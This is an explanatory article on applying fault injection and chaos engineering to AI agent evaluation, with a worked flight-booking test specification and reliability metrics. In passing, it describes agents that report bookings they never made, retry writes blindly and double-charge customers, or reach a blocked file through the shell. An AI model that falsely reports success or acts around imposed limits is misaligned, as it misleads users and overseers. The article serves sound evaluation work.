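# Fault injection and chaos engineering in the evaluation of AI agents

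## Chaos engineering and what changes when the system is an agent

In fault injection, an engineer breaks one part of a system on purpose and records how the rest responds. Engineers first used it to test computer hardware, and then programs. In the 2000s large internet companies began using it, and one version they used later became known as chaos engineering. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied it to AI agents. They make one of the agent's tools time out or return half a file, then record what the agent does next and what it tells the user.

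### An agent at work

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The model only produces text, so to take an action it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a particular function, query, command or web action. A program called the *harness* runs the call and passes the result back to the model as text. The model then writes another call or a final answer. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and results is the *trajectory* of the run.

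Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a Lisbon-to-Oslo flight from Tuesday to Thursday morning if the change costs no more than 100 euros. The harness offers three tools, which look up a booking, search for flights and change a booking. The agent looks up the booking, searches Thursday's flights, finds one at 9:40 for 60 euros more, calls the change tool, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that the new flight is booked. An evaluator can check this run without reading the conversation, by confirming that the airline's database holds one booking, for Thursday at 9:40, with a single extra charge of 60 euros.

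If the change tool times out, the airline's system may or may not have changed the booking, and the agent can't tell which from the timeout message. A careful agent looks up the booking again before doing anything else. A less careful one repeats the call, perhaps charging the customer twice, or confirms a change that may not have been made. If the search tool returns only part of its list, with no error message, the agent may see only afternoon flights and tell the customer that there are no morning flights.

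### From chips to data centres

Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer surveyed the older practice in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (April 1997). Computers for railway signalling and similar work have mechanisms that detect faults and recover from them, but real faults are too rare to show whether those mechanisms work, so engineers caused faults deliberately. They forced currents onto a chip's pins with probes, exposed a processor to heavy-ion radiation in a vacuum chamber, or used software to corrupt memory while a program ran. A typical set-up had a generator that supplied the target system's workload, an injector that drew faults from a library, and a monitor that recorded the effects. An agent evaluation has much the same parts. The task is the workload, the injector can sit between the harness and a tool, and the trajectory is the monitor's record.

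Some of the early findings could appear in a paper on agents. Experiments with Ferrari, an injection tool from the University of Texas, showed that error detection depended heavily on the type of fault, and that many faults in input/output routines and system libraries went undetected because programs seldom used those routines. Hsueh and colleagues also identified a limit that applies to every later version of the method. Injection can show how a system responds to a fault, but not the average time between failures in the field, because the engineer decides when the faults happen. Similarly, a study in which half the runs with a broken booking tool end badly does not measure how often booking tools break.

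Planted errors have also been used to test people. In the early 1970s Gerald Weinberg, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, proposed a system that would add random errors to a programmer's code and record their locations without revealing them to the programmer. He took the idea from radar surveillance, where an operator might watch a screen for eight hours waiting for an event that almost never happened. Artificial events kept the operators alert, and because the system recorded when it inserted each one, it could score each operator. Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain undiscovered. If a tester finds 15 of 20 planted errors, and also 30 errors that nobody planted, the 75% success rate suggests about 40 real errors in all, ten of them still hidden. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Testing an agent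 is in some ways closer to testing a radar operator than to irradiating a processor, since what matters is whether the agent notices that something it reads is wrong.

Amazon began regularly and deliberately causing major failures in its own systems in 2003, and Google followed in 2006. Netflix took up the idea around 2010. It had moved its systems to rented servers in Amazon's cloud, any of which could disappear without warning, and had designed its software to survive such losses. To test this design, it built Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly disables servers in production, while customers are using them. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. Chaos Monkey ran in the middle of the business day, with engineers standing by. A server that fails completely is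 easier to deal with, because other servers can take over its work. A server that responds slowly or only some of the time is harder to spot, so Netflix built Latency Monkey, which added artificial delays to the messages between its services.

### A chaos experiment, step by step

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), written by seven people at Netflix and first published in 2016, elaborates on principles they had already posted online. The term was also in use by then, and appears in the title of a Microsoft post from July 2015. The article defines chaos engineering as "experimenting on a distributed system in order to build confidence" that the system can withstand turbulent conditions in production. A distributed system is one whose programs run on many machines and exchange messages over a network. The article's worked example is bookmarks, a service that remembers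 where a viewer stopped watching. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the same example to show how the platform Netflix later built runs such experiments, including the number of servers involved.

A chaos experiment begins with a measurable output that shows whether the system is behaving normally. Netflix uses the number of users who start a video each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern and reflects what customers care about more directly than processor load does. Engineers also monitor processor load and similar metrics, and may end an experiment early because of them, but the experiment's prediction is about video starts.

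That prediction must be falsifiable. For example, if the bookmarks service stops working, the interface should start films from the beginning. Viewers would lose their place, but just as many as before should start a video.

To inject the fault, the platform randomly picks 1% of active users as the experimental group and another 1% as the control group. In the example, the program that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers. The platform creates two small copies of it, with two servers each, and sends each group to its own copy. Requests from the experimental group carry an extra label, and any program that reads the label returns an error instead of calling bookmarks. The control group gets its own copy because running on a small, newly started copy could itself reduce video starts. If the control group stayed on the main servers, which would be simpler, nobody could tell that drop apart from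 the effect of the fault.

Statistical software then compares the two groups' figures. A difference means the engineers have found a weakness. Otherwise, according to the online statement *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the harder they have tried to disturb the system's normal behaviour, the more confidence they gain in it.

The last element is limiting the damage an experiment can do. In an extreme example, the 1986 Chernobyl accident began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps, according to O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*. Netflix's platform runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at their desks, and all experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any one region. The platform also stops an experiment automatically if it harms customers too much. Netflix's main monitoring data lag by about five minutes, so a separate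 program counts successful and failed video starts and reports them every second.

Basiri and colleagues experiment in production, despite the risk to real customers, because Netflix cannot reproduce its whole system in a test environment. They say they would do so even if it could, because simulated clients never behave quite like real ones. Running in production is one of their four principles. The others are to build the hypothesis around normal behaviour, vary real-world events, and automate the experiments so that they keep running as the system changes.

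### Faulty error handling

A service survives a fault only if its error-handling code works, and that code seldom runs. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly sampled, user-reported failures in five widely used data storage and processing systems (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it incorrectly. The share was only 25% among the non-catastrophic failures.

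Some of the mistakes were crude. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. HBase lost data this way when an attempt to split a large table in two failed. It had already removed the old entry, and the handler only logged "split failed". In another case, a programmer had left a "TODO" comment in place of the error handling, and the omission took down a production cluster of 4,000 machines.

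The 92% is a share of catastrophic failures, so it doesn't measure how often error handling goes wrong. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, errors that the code handled well never became failures, so they never entered the sample. The sample is also narrow, since the systems are all of one broad kind and 21 of the 48 cases come from HBase.

The study also supports chaos engineering less clearly than one might expect. Basiri and colleagues cite the 92% as a reason to inject realistic faults. But the five systems had already been tested with random error injection, and the bugs it missed often appeared only after a rare sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggested starting from the error-handling code and working back to a test that triggers it. By their count, a unit test, which exercises one small piece of code, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures, and three machines were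 enough to reproduce 98%. This weakens the case for testing on live customers, but only somewhat, because reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one.

Engineers can work backwards from an error handler only if one exists. HDFS has 2,652 blocks of code that catch errors, and a patient team could review them all. An agent lacks most of this code. When a booking tool times out, for example, the model generates its next step from the timeout message, so the error handling is determined only during the run. Some harnesses may retry failed calls automatically, and engineers can test that part in the ordinary way. To test how the model handles a fault, they have to inject the fault and observe the run.

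### What changes with an agent

Because the model generates a new response each time, the same instructions and the same fault can produce different trajectories. After the timeout, the agent may look up the booking in one run and repeat the call in the next, so a single run proves little. Netflix's viewers also vary in their behavior, but Netflix can average over 1% of a very large audience, while an evaluator of agents has to pay for every run.

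Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an agent. A streaming service can track video starts per second, which fall when viewers cannot watch. An agent, however, can keep running while its answer is wrong. If it reports a flight booking it never made, it can still send its messages on time and end the conversation politely, so a monitoring screen looks the same as it would after a successful booking. The evaluator therefore needs to measure whether the agent reached the correct end state and reported it truthfully, and to check both against a source other than the agent's own account, such as the airline's database.

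What the experiment measures has changed as well. A chaos experiment asks whether a service stayed up. With an agent, the question is what it did about the fault, and the infrastructure may be down for the whole run without spoiling the test. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, draw this distinction on ground where both questions arise. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and engineers already have mature tools for breaking clusters to see whether they hold. Odmark and colleagues break a cluster in order to grade the AI agent that has to repair it. (In the flight example the fault lies in the agent's own tools, which is a different situation for the agent, but the logic of the grading carries over.) Each of their scenarios specifies one fault, its true cause, the conditions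 that count as a repair and the conditions that count as new damage. The agent's score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.20 × detected + 0.30 × diagnosed + 0.30 × fixed + 0.20 × no new damage

An agent scores 0.70 if it notices the fault, names the right cause and breaks nothing, but fails to repair the fault. An agent also scores 0.70 if it notices the fault, names an entirely wrong cause, and still repairs the fault without doing harm. An operator might trust these two agents with very different jobs, so the four separate scores are more informative than the total.

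Odmark and colleagues also separate the agent's errors from errors in the test equipment. If the injector crashes before the agent can act, they exclude the run from any claim about the agent. An accidental fault in the test equipment can look just like a planted one to the agent. In their own project, a bug in the index of their database of past incidents sometimes returned empty results. By their account, it would have led them to publish a wrong claim had they not caught it.

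All of this is separate from using agents to design and run chaos experiments on other software.

Most agent studies run in a sandbox, a closed environment with invented customers and bookings. They inject faults and compare the results with an undisturbed run, but they don't do so in production, which Basiri and colleagues made part of the definition of chaos engineering. Strictly speaking, these studies do fault injection. In a sandbox, the evaluator knows the true state of every booking and can reset it to run the task again, and mistakes don't harm real travellers. However, simulated customers and tidy databases differ from real ones in ways that nobody has listed, a drawback Netflix's engineers were unwilling to accept. Moving agent experiments into production would be difficult because failures can take much longer to detect. Netflix learns of failed video starts within seconds and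 can stop an experiment just as quickly, but a traveller whose agent has reported a nonexistent booking may not discover the error until they reach the airport.

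## Choosing a fault and injecting it

In a sandbox, an evaluator can break any tool in any way, and the choice of fault determines what the experiment measures. If a flight search returns an error, the run mostly tests whether the agent tries again. A search that returns only half the flights, with no error or warning, tests whether the agent notices that some are missing. The evaluator also has to decide where to insert the fault and what triggers it, then confirm afterwards that it occurred.

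### Kinds of fault

An *explicit* fault shows the agent an error, such as a timeout message or "permission denied". A *silent* fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete, with no error. Either kind can be *transient* (a retry may clear it) or *permanent* (it lasts for the rest of the run).

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) further divides explicit errors by what the agent should do next. After an HTTP 503 ("service unavailable"), the agent should repeat the call. If an edit fails because an argument is empty, it should fill in the argument. If a service requires an access token the agent doesn't have, retrying won't help, so the agent should stop and tell the user. For some errors, such as a missing file, the paper names no single correct action, because the agent may need to try another path, use another command or report the error. An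 evaluator who injects a missing-file error therefore has to work out from the task which responses count as correct.

Whether the call reads or writes also matters. A flight search changes nothing, so the agent can safely repeat it. A write changes something outside the agent, and if the response is lost, the agent can't tell whether the change went through, as with the timed-out booking change. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, consider a call that pays an invoice. The agent may pay twice, leave the invoice unpaid, or request a refund to be safe and collect money for a payment that never happened. Waiting avoids these errors but leaves the job unfinished.

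When an agent does not know whether a request took effect, it can recover safely only if the tool provides a way to do so, such as a status query or a guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once (an *idempotent* operation). In the flight-booking task, the agent can look up the booking. If the evaluator breaks the look-up as well, no agent can safely finish the task, and the best response is to tell the customer that the outcome is unknown.

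The table below gives eight faults as they might appear in the flight-booking task.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Kind | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Request timed out" from the change tool | Explicit, usually transient, on a write | Look up the booking and repeat the change only if it still shows Tuesday |
| Rate limit | "Too many requests, retry in 20 seconds" | Explicit, transient, on a read or write | Wait 20 seconds and repeat the same call |
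| Missing tool | "Unknown tool" from the flight search | Explicit, permanent, on a read | Use another tool that lists flights, or tell the customer that the search is unavailable |
| Renamed parameter | "Unknown parameter: date. Expected: departure_date" | Explicit, permanent for the old name, on a read | Repeat the call with the new name |
| Truncated result | Six flights, under a heading that gives the total as 14 | Silent, on a read | Fetch the other eight, or say that the list is incomplete |
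| Stale value | A fare difference of 60 euros with yesterday's date, when today's is 130 | Silent, on a read | Get today's fare before changing the booking |
| Locked database | "Database is locked" from the change tool | Explicit, usually transient, on a write | Wait, repeat a limited number of times, then report the problem |
| False success message | "Booking changed", while the booking still shows Tuesday | Silent, on a write | Look up the booking, then repeat the change or report the problem |

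An agent can detect each silent fault in the table by looking up a total, a date, or a booking. Without such a clue, a shortened list looks exactly like a complete one, and an agent that accepts it has made no avoidable mistake. Before running any agent, the evaluator should check that a person with the same tools could discover the fault.

### How tools fail without injection

Some evaluators inject no faults and rely on the problems that occur in real services. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 production servers. The agents reached the servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard interface between agents and tools. They encountered rate limits, results split into pages, mismatched versions of data formats, and transient errors.

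Bandi and colleagues do not count these events, but they report an automated diagnosis that attributes 10.3% of about 6,900 failures to failed error recovery. The share ranges from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18.8% for GLM-4.7. Like Yuan and colleagues' 92%, these are shares of failures, so they exclude runs in which an agent recovered from an error.

Tool errors are common even in successful runs. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, 94.2% of the passing runs with the coding agent Claude Code contained at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of the runs that did not pass, possibly because the agent tried less in the runs without errors. The median rates were 5.6 and 4.4 errors per 100 tool results, respectively.

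These are raw counts, however, and an error message doesn't always mean a tool is broken. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats a search that reports "no results" as working. It treats a command line that answers "permission denied" or "file not found" the same way, because the command line ran the command and reported what happened. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) separates failed calls caused by a bad argument that the agent wrote, a service that is down, and a malformed response that nobody checked. Only the last two resemble an injected fault, so the rate of real tool faults is probably lower than the error counts suggest.

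Silent failures are harder to count, but an audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, gives some idea of their causes. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) reports that, among 15 tools checked by hand, many failures occurred while the service was available. The tool gave access to only part of the underlying data because it left out fields, lacked a filter or stopped after the first page. The audit does not estimate how common such failures are. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that most failures in a deployed clinical workflow came from outside systems. Some clinicians lacked permission to place orders in a particular department, and some patient records had duplicates or had disappeared.

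The largest numbers come from Trofimov and Novikov, who in July 2026 contacted all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry and asked each for its list of tools. Of these, 4,318 (47%) failed to connect and another 74 timed out. These figures are easy to misread, because Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools and did not investigate why the connections failed. Many of the servers may have been offline for months, which is different from a tool that fails halfway through a booking.

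This work suggests which faults to include, but none of it gives the frequencies that an evaluator would need to copy real conditions. Timeouts and network errors are the obvious choices, but refused permissions, missing pages and bad records also occur in practice. The evaluator should report results for each fault separately, because an average over eight injected faults depends on how often the evaluator injected each one.

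Tool faults also do not cover every way a task can go wrong. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. Breaking tools one at a time would not have exposed this problem, because every tool worked.

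### Where to insert the fault

The simplest place to inject a fault is a wrapper, a layer of code around the tool that intercepts each call. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) wraps each tool of an agent built with LangChain, a common framework, without changing the agent or the tools. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, the guide to a current toolkit, describes a plugin that works similarly. Some of its effects cancel the call before the tool runs and return a timeout, a network error, an execution error or a validation error. Others let the tool run and then damage the response by shortening text fields, removing fields or filling them with garbage.

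For writes, it matters whether the fault is injected before or after the tool runs. If the plugin cancels a call to change a booking and reports a timeout, the booking has not changed. An agent that retries without checking whether the change went through will succeed every time, and the test will reward a habit that could charge a real customer twice. To imitate a lost confirmation, the wrapper has to let the tool run, keep the change and replace only the response. None of the tool effects listed in the Strands guide does this, so an evaluator would have to write one.

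A wrapper also affects only the tool it surrounds. If it makes a file-reading tool fail, an agent that can run shell commands may open the same file through the shell. Evaluators sometimes want to observe this kind of recovery, but it undermines the experiment if they meant to block all access to the file and overlooked the shell.

A proxy sits on the network between the harness and the service. It can replay responses from an earlier run and alter one of them, which gives every agent the same data and needs no live service. It can also reproduce details that a wrapper may leave out, such as status codes. However, it cannot answer calls that were not recorded, and agents often recover from a fault by making a new call, such as a narrower search. Replaying a write also doesn't change any stored data. If the agent changes a booking and then looks it up, the proxy must have kept track of the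 change, or it will return the old booking and create a second fault. Simulated tools, which Strands Agents also offers, can answer new calls, but the evaluator must then keep the simulated answers consistent with one another.

The evaluator can instead break a real file system or database, for instance by locking a table or removing permission to read a file. The agent then gets a real error message and can't avoid the fault by using a different command. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, took this approach with an SQLite database, terminating processes at chosen points before and after a write. A separate record in the database showed what had happened. Xu replayed 96 stored model responses, so the results concern the software around the model, not the model's decisions. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler versions of the software repeated the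 write 117 times. The full version, which kept a ledger of actions and gave each one a fixed identity, never repeated it.

Real components take longer to set up and reset, and a healthy database will not return a false success message unless someone alters the program between it and the agent. Some failures that sound physical are also produced in software. Xu's storage errors were software exceptions, and Xu does not claim that terminating a process is equivalent to cutting the power.

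The last option is to inject faults into the connection to the model, as AgentChaos does according to Woo and colleagues' review of earlier work. The Strands plugin can also replace the model's turn with a refusal or a blank reply. Faults like these imitate problems at the model's provider and show how the harness handles them. This is a poor way to imitate a broken tool, because by the time an interceptor could rewrite a tool result on its way to the model, the tool has run and the harness has received the original result.

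### What sets the fault off

The evaluator can make tools fail at random. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Meta that gives agents everyday tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its Noise part adds disturbances to 160 existing scenarios. Under the default settings given in *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, a tool fails at random with a probability of 0.1, and ten irrelevant events a minute, such as incoming emails, arrive while the agent works. Some tools also have altered descriptions or parameters. The scoring program compares the agent's writes with an annotated solution and ignores its reads, so an agent can check its work freely, but an extra write fails the run.

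GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the best of the 2025 models tested, solved 35.4% of the Noise scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 27.7%, and most models scored below 20%. On the five undisturbed parts of the benchmark, GPT-5 averaged 48.2% and Claude 37.6%, but the comparison is rough because the Noise scenarios are a subset of those parts and may be harder or easier than the rest. Even if they are equally hard, the gap of 10 to 13 points combines the effects of failed calls, altered tools and distracting events, and these scores can't be used to measure each effect separately.

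Random failure also treats tasks of different lengths unequally. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, a run of *n* calls meets no fault with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.1, the three-call flight booking runs without a fault 73% of the time. An 11-call task has no faults in only 31% of runs, exactly one in 38%, and two or more in the remaining 30%. Eleven calls is not unusual, since the reference solutions in MCP-Atlas average 9.8. A longer task may therefore show a larger drop even if the agent handles each fault equally well. A careful agent may also show a larger drop than one that never checks its work, because looking up the booking before and after every change adds calls that can fail.

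The evaluator could lower *p* for longer tasks. *p* would have to be about 0.21 for three calls and 0.06 for eleven to give a 50% chance of at least one fault. But the agent decides how many calls to make, so the evaluator doesn't know *n* in advance.

Drawing afresh at each call also makes every fault transient. Even at a failure rate of 40%, three attempts in a row fail only 6.4% of the time, so an agent that simply repeats failed calls can do well in such a test without having to look for another route. This may help explain a result in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unprompted. As the failure probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4, a Claude model kept solving 40–45% of the tasks, while a Llama model fell from 20% to 8%.

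The evaluator chooses which call will fail when using a fixed target. Choosing it by position, such as the third call of the run, is unreliable because one agent's third call may be a search and another's a booking change. It is better to name the tool and the occasion, such as the first valid call to the booking-change tool. The specification should also state how long the fault lasts, since the correct response depends on whether the fault clears after one call or never clears. A fixed target is useful for comparing agents because every agent that reaches it faces the same problem. Random failure is still useful for finding weak points that nobody thought to target.

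### Checking that the fault fired

An injector can fail without anyone noticing. Xu's experiments included a fault in which the database completes a write but the response arrives late or never. The original runs left no direct record of whether the injector had dropped or delayed the response. Xu therefore did not assume the fault had occurred, and ran supplementary trials in which the injector wrote a receipt each time. In those trials, the simpler software repeated the write in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none.

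A useful record of an injected fault contains the call, its arguments, the original response and the altered one. The evaluator can use it to confirm that the fault fired once and on the intended call. The trajectory shows whether the altered response reached the model. Some harnesses retry failed calls automatically, so if the fault clears after one call, the model sees only a normal result and the run tests the harness rather than the model.

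The remaining check is that nothing else changed. The state of the sandbox just before the fault should match its state at the same point in a *clean run* (a run of the same task with no fault). Clean runs should also pass through the wrapper, with the fault switched off, in case the wrapper slows the calls or rearranges the responses. Netflix gave its control group a separate copy of the service for the same reason. An error message that the real tool would never produce may also affect how the agent responds. ChaosLLM, for example, signals an unreachable tool with its own exception, and in five runs the smallest model passed the raw text on to the user.

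### When the agent never calls the broken tool

A correctly installed fault has no effect if the agent doesn't use the tool, and ChaosLLM, a small early study, shows how misleading the results can then be. Iannillo gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) five simple tasks, such as converting 150 euros into dollars at a rate of 1.1. Each model attempted each task three times under each of five permanent faults, for a total of 225 runs with a 60-second limit per run. Adding up the published counts for the three models gives 45 runs per fault.

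| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer | Timed out | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow response | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No response at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Garbled result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

When a tool never responded, agents still answered correctly in a third of the runs. Iannillo read the trajectories and found that in all 15 of those runs the agent had done the sum itself without calling the blocked tool, so they don't show recovery from the fault. The model o3 gave 9 correct answers out of 15, against 3 for each of the other two models, mostly because it was better at arithmetic without a calculator. Only one task forced every model to call a tool. It asked how many years ago someone had discovered gravity, so the agent needed today's date. All three models ran out of time on this task when the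 date tool did not respond.

Those timeouts are also weak evidence about the models. While a tool hangs, the harness waits and the model gets no turn, so this tests only whether the harness has a timer. If a slow response arrives within the time limit, the model receives the same text as usual and has no sign of the delay. To test how a model handles a timeout, the evaluator has to make sure the model receives a timeout message.

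The slightly wrong results are more informative. The injector changed each number by a small random amount or altered a character of text, and 24 of the 45 runs ended in a wrong answer. The tasks are so simple that the agents could have checked the results themselves, which suggests a real weakness, at least in these older models. The three are still hard to rank because Iannillo doesn't report how often each one called the faulty tool.

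Discarding the runs in which the fault never fired does not solve this selection problem, because the agent's own behaviour decides which runs remain, and those may be the runs in which it found the task difficult. Keeping every run causes a different distortion. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs without a fault and 30% of runs with one. If the first calls the broken tool in 40% of its runs and the second in 80%, their overall success rates are 66% and 42%, a difference of 24 points, even though they handle the fault equally badly. The evaluator should therefore report how often the fault fired, the success rate over all runs, and the success rate over the runs in which it fired.

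A better remedy is to choose a task that the agent cannot do without the tool. No model can work out from its training which seat a customer has booked. For part of their work, Woo and colleagues instead start each comparison from the same stored conversation, in which the call has already failed, and record the model's next action, so every run includes the fault. Because the earlier steps are fixed, this method cannot show whether an agent would have reached the fault by itself or would have prepared for it differently.

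### A complete specification

Current guidance agrees on much of this procedure, but it is based on engineering experience and includes no experimental results. Strands Agents recommends running the agent without faults for comparison, then breaking one tool at a time, and only then trying combinations. Its toolkit allows one effect per tool in each test case. It also recommends matching the fault to the tool, using network errors for outside services and execution errors for local calculations. Finally, it advises tracking how much text the model processes, since a sharp rise suggests endless retries and a sharp fall suggests that the agent gives up too early.

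AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* focuses on the infrastructure beneath the agent, where AWS's own fault injection service can slow requests, stop machines or cut network links. It asks teams to write down beforehand which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS warns that running the experiment without such criteria "gives you an interesting demo". It recommends running the experiments at least monthly, blocking a release if they fail, and rehearsing with the operations staff every quarter. Unlike Netflix, AWS recommends keeping the experiments out of production.

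The specification below applies these points to the flight-booking task. It uses two versions of a timeout, both of which return the same message to the agent. In version A the booking has changed, and in version B it has not. An agent that always repeats the call gets B right but charges the customer twice in A. An agent that always assumes success is right in A by luck but misinforms the customer in B. To pass both versions, an agent has to look up the booking.

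| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Task | Move the Lisbon-to-Oslo booking from Tuesday to Thursday morning if the change costs no more than 100 euros |
| Starting state | One booking, for Tuesday, and a free seat at 9:40 on Thursday for 60 euros more. The change tool charges 60 euros every time it runs, even if the customer is already on that flight |
| Tools | Booking look-up, flight search and booking change, with the harness's automatic retries switched off |
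| Kind of fault | Explicit, transient, on a write |
| Injection point | A wrapper around the change tool |
| Trigger | The first call to the change tool with valid arguments. The tool rejects invalid calls as usual, and these do not set off the fault |
| Version A | The wrapper runs the change, withholds the confirmation and returns the timeout message |
| Version B | The wrapper returns the timeout message without running the change |
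| Message | "Request timed out after 30 seconds", in the format of the tool's real errors |
| Duration | One call, after which the tool works normally |
| Correct response | Look up the booking. In A, confirm the new flight to the customer. In B, repeat the change once and then confirm it |
| Pass | The database holds one booking, for Thursday at 9:40, with one charge of 60 euros, and the agent reports this correctly |
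| Honest failure | The agent stops and tells the customer that it could not confirm the change. Count this separately from a false report |
| Receipt | The call and its arguments, the original response (in A) and the altered one, and the state of the booking before and after. There must be exactly one receipt, and the trajectory must contain the altered response |
| Fault never fired | Count these runs and keep them in the overall success rate, but leave them out of the recovery rate |
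| Invalid run | The injector crashed, fired more than once or changed anything not listed here. Exclude the run and repeat it |
| Comparison | Clean runs of the same task through the same wrapper, with the fault switched off |

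## Baselines, repeated runs and sample size

The specification above calls for more than one clean run because an agent given the same task twice may end in different states. Suppose the flight-booking agent succeeds in 90% of its clean runs. Two clean runs will both succeed only 81% of the time, so an evaluator who compares one clean run with one run containing a fault will sometimes see a difference that the fault did not cause. The problem can be much worse. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

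*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task that each model attempted three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. If someone had injected a fault into only the third run, the fault would have appeared to lower Qwen's score and raise Gemini's.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. With one run per task, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was counted. The trajectories diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different strategies. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting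 at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests on the same server. One run per task is therefore not enough to measure a fault that lowers an agent's score by three points.

### Success on every run

The usual measure of consistency is *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced it as a counterpart to the older *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If an agent completes a task half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@8 is relevant to a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep the best one, while pass^8 is relevant to an airline whose customers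 each get a single attempt.

If every task succeeds in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so the agent gets through eight runs without a failure only 43% of the time. This calculation needs the success rate of each task, and the average over tasks is not a substitute. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is 58%. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth never does, pass^8 is 90%. The model GPT-4o, for example, succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks and on all eight runs for 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Raising 0.61 to the eighth power would have predicted 2%.

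Current models differ widely in how consistently they solve the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average success rate, 58.3% and 57.4%. But Astra solved 46.9% of tasks in all 20 runs (pass^20) and 71.0% at least once, while Kimi-K3 solved 17.6% in all 20 runs and 93.9% at least once. Astra tends to solve a task every time or never, and Kimi-K3 solves most tasks only some of the time. If Astra fails under a fault on a task it has solved 20 times out of 20, the fault is probably responsible, but the same failure by Kimi-K3 on a task it solves half the time is very weak evidence that the fault had an effect.

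There are two ways to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, and they can give different results. Suppose a task succeeds in nine of ten runs and *k* is 8. The τ-bench estimator calculates the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no failure, which is 9 of 45, or 20%. Li and colleagues instead raise the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 43%. They chose this method because the τ-bench estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than *k* successes, but their own estimates are too high on average. In their results, GPT-5.4 has a pass^20 of 30.6%, although only 25.2% of its tasks succeeded on all 20 runs.

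### The reliability surface

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined repeated runs with fault injection. The benchmark varies three things: the number of repetitions *k*, how much the wording of the task has changed (ε), and the intensity of the faults (λ). Together they define the *reliability surface*:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with wording altered to level ε and faults at intensity λ

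A low value of ε introduces synonyms, reordered constraints and different date formats into the request. A higher value adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The rewording should not change what the user wants, so a program can check every version against the same end state. In one travel task, the agent must book the cheaper of two flights from London to Paris for Bob, and the program checks for a confirmed reservation in his name.

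Gupta used five tasks in each of four simulated domains (scheduling, travel, customer support and e-commerce). He tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs, at three levels of ε and two of λ, and ran every combination twice, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs, used to compare types of fault, brought the total to 1,280. The measured surface is therefore a grid of six points at *k* = 2, and each point rests on 40 runs for a given model and design.

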